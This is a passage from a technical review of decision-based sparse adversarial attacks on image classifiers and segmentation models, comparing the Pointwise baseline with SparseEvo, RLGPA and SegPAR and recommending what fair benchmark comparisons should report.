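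SparseEvo outperformed Pointwise in targeted attacks in 2022. In 2026, RLGPA had lower medians than Pointwise in every setting that Zhou and colleagues tested, though these medians are counts of coordinates, which may make both attacks look better. Foolbox's description is now out of date, at least for anyone with a limited number of queries.

Pointwise can still be useful to researchers who test their own models. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds for each image. Even an attack that is weaker on average can find the smallest change for some images.

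Rauber and colleagues started Foolbox partly because implementations of the same attack often differed in their details. Public implementations of Pointwise later came to differ too. With its default settings, Huawei's version can leave nearly all of an ImageNet photograph changed.

### Strong enough to be worth beating

A Pointwise result is not very informative if the query budget is much smaller than the number of coordinates where the starting image differs from the original. Pointwise then can't finish its first pass, and its score depends mainly on the budget.

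| Attack | Coordinates changed at the start | Query budget | Budget divided by changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted, noise in 1% of coordinates | 1,505 | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 3,072 | 2,000 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 150,528 | 20,000 | 0.13 |

In untargeted attacks on small images, Pointwise usually finishes within a few hundred queries, so a new attack can beat it only by choosing better pixels. SparseEvo and Pointwise perform so similarly here that the two published comparisons differ on which has the lower median. Vo and colleagues describe Pointwise as effective in untargeted attacks and on low-resolution images, even though they had reason to stress its weaknesses.

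Pointwise is a weak baseline for targeted attacks on large images, because any method that resets enough pixels at once will beat it, even if it picks them at random. The same is partly true of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The abstract of Zhou and colleagues' paper reports a success rate of 61% for RLGPA at a sparsity of 0.01, compared with 0% for Pointwise. But the median Pointwise run in their tests still had 22% of the coordinates changed when it ran out of queries, down from 42% halfway through, so the 0% probably reflects the query budget more than the attack's choice of pixels. SparseEvo, which reached 25%, is a more informative comparison.

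A better baseline for these cases would be a version of Pointwise that resets whole pixels in random groups, each containing 0.2% of the pixels still changed. On ImageNet, it would take about 2,300 successful queries to go from 50,176 changed pixels to 500, at which point each group is a single pixel and the attack becomes ordinary Pointwise. Even if only a third of the queries succeeded, getting to that point would use about 6,900 of the 20,000 available. On some networks, the image would need more than 500 changed pixels to keep the target label, but the result would then depend on the network as well as the query budget.

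Vo and colleagues took a step in this direction by testing Pointwise with groups of a fixed size. The strength of the baseline matters because a weak one can make a new method look better than it is. Suya and colleagues give an example from another kind of black-box attack. They took a baseline that had lost to a newer method and let it use substitute models, which the newer method already had. With that change, the original paper's claim no longer held.

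### A test on image segmentation

*SegPAR* (Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Pointwise and SparseEvo as baselines for an attack on segmentation models, which label each pixel as, for example, road, pedestrian or sky. Its results show how well these two attacks work on a task other than image classification.

Both baselines need a yes-or-no test of success. Song and colleagues define the success ratio as the share of pixels whose predicted label differs from the model's original prediction:

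success ratio = pixels with a new label / all pixels.

With a threshold τ of 0.3, for example, Pointwise keeps a reset if at least 30% of the pixels still have a new label afterwards.

The researchers gave each attack 1,000 queries per image and used 100 images from each of three datasets. They tried several values of τ for Pointwise and SparseEvo and reported the run that came closest to changing 5% of the pixels. They measured each attack's effect with mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divided the overlap between the predicted and correct areas by the total area the two cover together. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

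SegPAR adds changes instead of removing them. It treats each class's region separately and learns which pixels to change and to what colours. It earns a reward for each pixel that gets a wrong label and loses one for each that goes back to its original label. A second rival, RFPAR, is an earlier attack of the same family that treats the image as a whole. Song and colleagues adapted it to use only labels.

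The table shows the results on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Each cell gives the mIoU after the attack, then the share of pixels changed.

| Model | mIoU before attack | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RFPAR | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 0.798 | 0.433 (5.72%) | 0.228 (5.43%) | 0.176 (4.51%) | 0.101 (3.33%) |
| PSPNet | 0.793 | 0.391 (5.78%) | 0.246 (4.50%) | 0.153 (4.61%) | 0.057 (3.53%) |
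| SegFormer | 0.802 | 0.594 (10.51%) | 0.602 (5.30%) | 0.566 (4.51%) | 0.341 (3.96%) |
| SETR | 0.780 | 0.607 (9.14%) | 0.602 (5.71%) | 0.527 (4.53%) | 0.481 (3.89%) |

On SegFormer, a transformer, Pointwise did about as much damage as SparseEvo but changed twice as many pixels. The gap was wider on a DeepLabv3 model trained to resist attacks. Both attacks lowered its mIoU from 0.710 to 0.502, but Pointwise changed 25.56% of the pixels and SparseEvo changed 9.56%. On the ordinary DeepLabv3, the two changed similar numbers of pixels, but Pointwise did much less damage.

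These figures probably reflect the starting noise more than Pointwise itself. Cityscapes photographs have 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about 2.1 million. If the researchers attacked them at full size and Pointwise reset at most one pixel per query, 1,000 queries could restore only 0.05% of the image. The noise on SegFormer must then have covered about 10.5% of the pixels at the start, and Pointwise removed almost none of it. SparseEvo resets a share of the remaining changes each time. At the rate it used for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it could halve the number of changes in about 173 successful queries.

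The choice of τ also affects the result. Song and colleagues say their baselines may slightly exceed the 5% target, which would favour the baselines. But 10.51% is about twice the target and 25.56% is about five times the target. With a lower τ, Pointwise would have started with less noise, so a finer search for τ might have come closer to 5%, though with less damage.

The goals no longer match either. Pointwise aims to remove changes while keeping the success ratio above τ, and further damage doesn't count toward its goal. SegPAR aims for as much damage as possible. The success ratio also differs from mIoU. Suppose traffic lights cover 0.2% of a street scene. Mislabelling all of them raises the success ratio by only 0.002 but can lower the mIoU by about 0.05, because traffic lights are one of 19 classes. An attack that goes through the classes one by one is better suited to mIoU.

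Segmentation also gives the attacker much more feedback than classification. A classifier's single label doesn't show whether a small change helped, but a segmentation map shows how many pixels have switched labels. SegPAR uses this count to guide its search, whereas Pointwise reduces the map to a single result, above or below τ.

A simple random search that uses label changes in place of scores is a much better baseline for segmentation than Pointwise. Song and colleagues ran this version of Sparse-RS on Cityscapes, where it lowered DeepLabv3's mIoU to 0.152 and PSPNet's to 0.139 with about 1,000 queries and 4.87% of the pixels changed. Pointwise reached only 0.433 and 0.391. SegPAR still clearly beats Sparse-RS, at 0.101 and 0.057 with fewer changed pixels, but by less than it beats Pointwise.

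### How standard the baseline is

Pointwise is a standard baseline only for decision-based sparse attacks, which are a small field. The SparseEvo, RLGPA and SegPAR papers all compare their attacks with it. In their review of such attacks in the BruSLeAttack paper, Vo and colleagues name only Pointwise and SparseEvo. But SparseEvo is starting to replace Pointwise even in this field. Zhou and colleagues include SparseEvo but not Pointwise in their comparison on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer at stricter sparsity thresholds.

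Papers on dense decision-based attacks use baselines other than Pointwise. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos) compares its attack with HopSkipJump, CGBA, the Triangle Attack and the evolutionary method (1+1)-CMA-ES. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and GeoDA as its general label-only baselines, and Sparse-RS and Square Attack where scores are available. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted label-only attack, builds on earlier dense attacks and cites HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and CGBA. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* traces the field from the Boundary Attack to HopSkipJump and its successors. This is reasonable, since all of these attacks are designed to minimise a different distance than Pointwise does.

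BruSLeAttack has become a common choice among sparse attacks that use scores. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses it as the sparse-attack baseline, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses it to test defences. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of an image with thin rectangles and compares this method with three attacks that also paint over small areas. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews query-based sparse attacks and mentions the extension to segmentation, but does not mention Pointwise.

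Other attacks have also replaced Pointwise in its original role of measuring how robust a model is in L0 distance. Cinà and colleagues compare σ-zero with 11 sparse attacks on digits, small photographs and ImageNet. Ten of the 11 use gradients, and the other is Sparse-RS. Researchers with full access to a model have little reason to use only its predicted labels, unless they suspect gradient masking. Even then, Sparse-RS is usually the stronger check if the model provides scores.

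### What a fair comparison should report

Rauber and colleagues ask researchers who use Foolbox to state its version, the test images, the attacks, any settings they changed, the definition of success and the distance. The version matters because even a minor release can change the results. Comparisons with Pointwise need some further details:

- What each query returns, and whether the count includes the search for a starting image.
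- How the researchers chose the starting images, and how many coordinates differ from the original at the start. All attacks should start from the same images where possible.
- The final number of changed pixels and of changed coordinates.
- Whether Pointwise resets coordinates, pixels or groups, and how many times it ran on each image.
- The results at several query budgets, with the share of Pointwise runs that finished.

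It would also help to let Pointwise finish at least once per image, outside the main comparison, to show whether a rival attack finds sparser adversarial images or only reaches the same sparsity sooner. On CIFAR-10, a targeted run needs about 3,100 queries in the simple case, only about one and a half times the usual budget of 2,000. On ImageNet, it may take 150,000 or more, so a small sample of images would have to do.

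Reported distances need to account for failed attacks. Cinà and colleagues count each failure as an infinite distance, as Schott and colleagues did. One attack in their tests succeeded on only 14.7% of the images for a CIFAR-10 network, so its median distance is infinite. A median over only the successes would not have reflected the failures.

Researchers should also report running time, because attacks with similar query counts can differ greatly in speed. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, their attack and another called IMPACT each used about 800 rounds of queries per image on average, but theirs took 0.22 seconds and IMPACT took 22.53. Duwe and colleagues found that (1+1)-CMA-ES took 12 times as long as their own attack on ImageNet, which they attribute to it producing only one new image at a time. Pointwise also produces one at a time, so researchers should report how many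 images they attacked in parallel.
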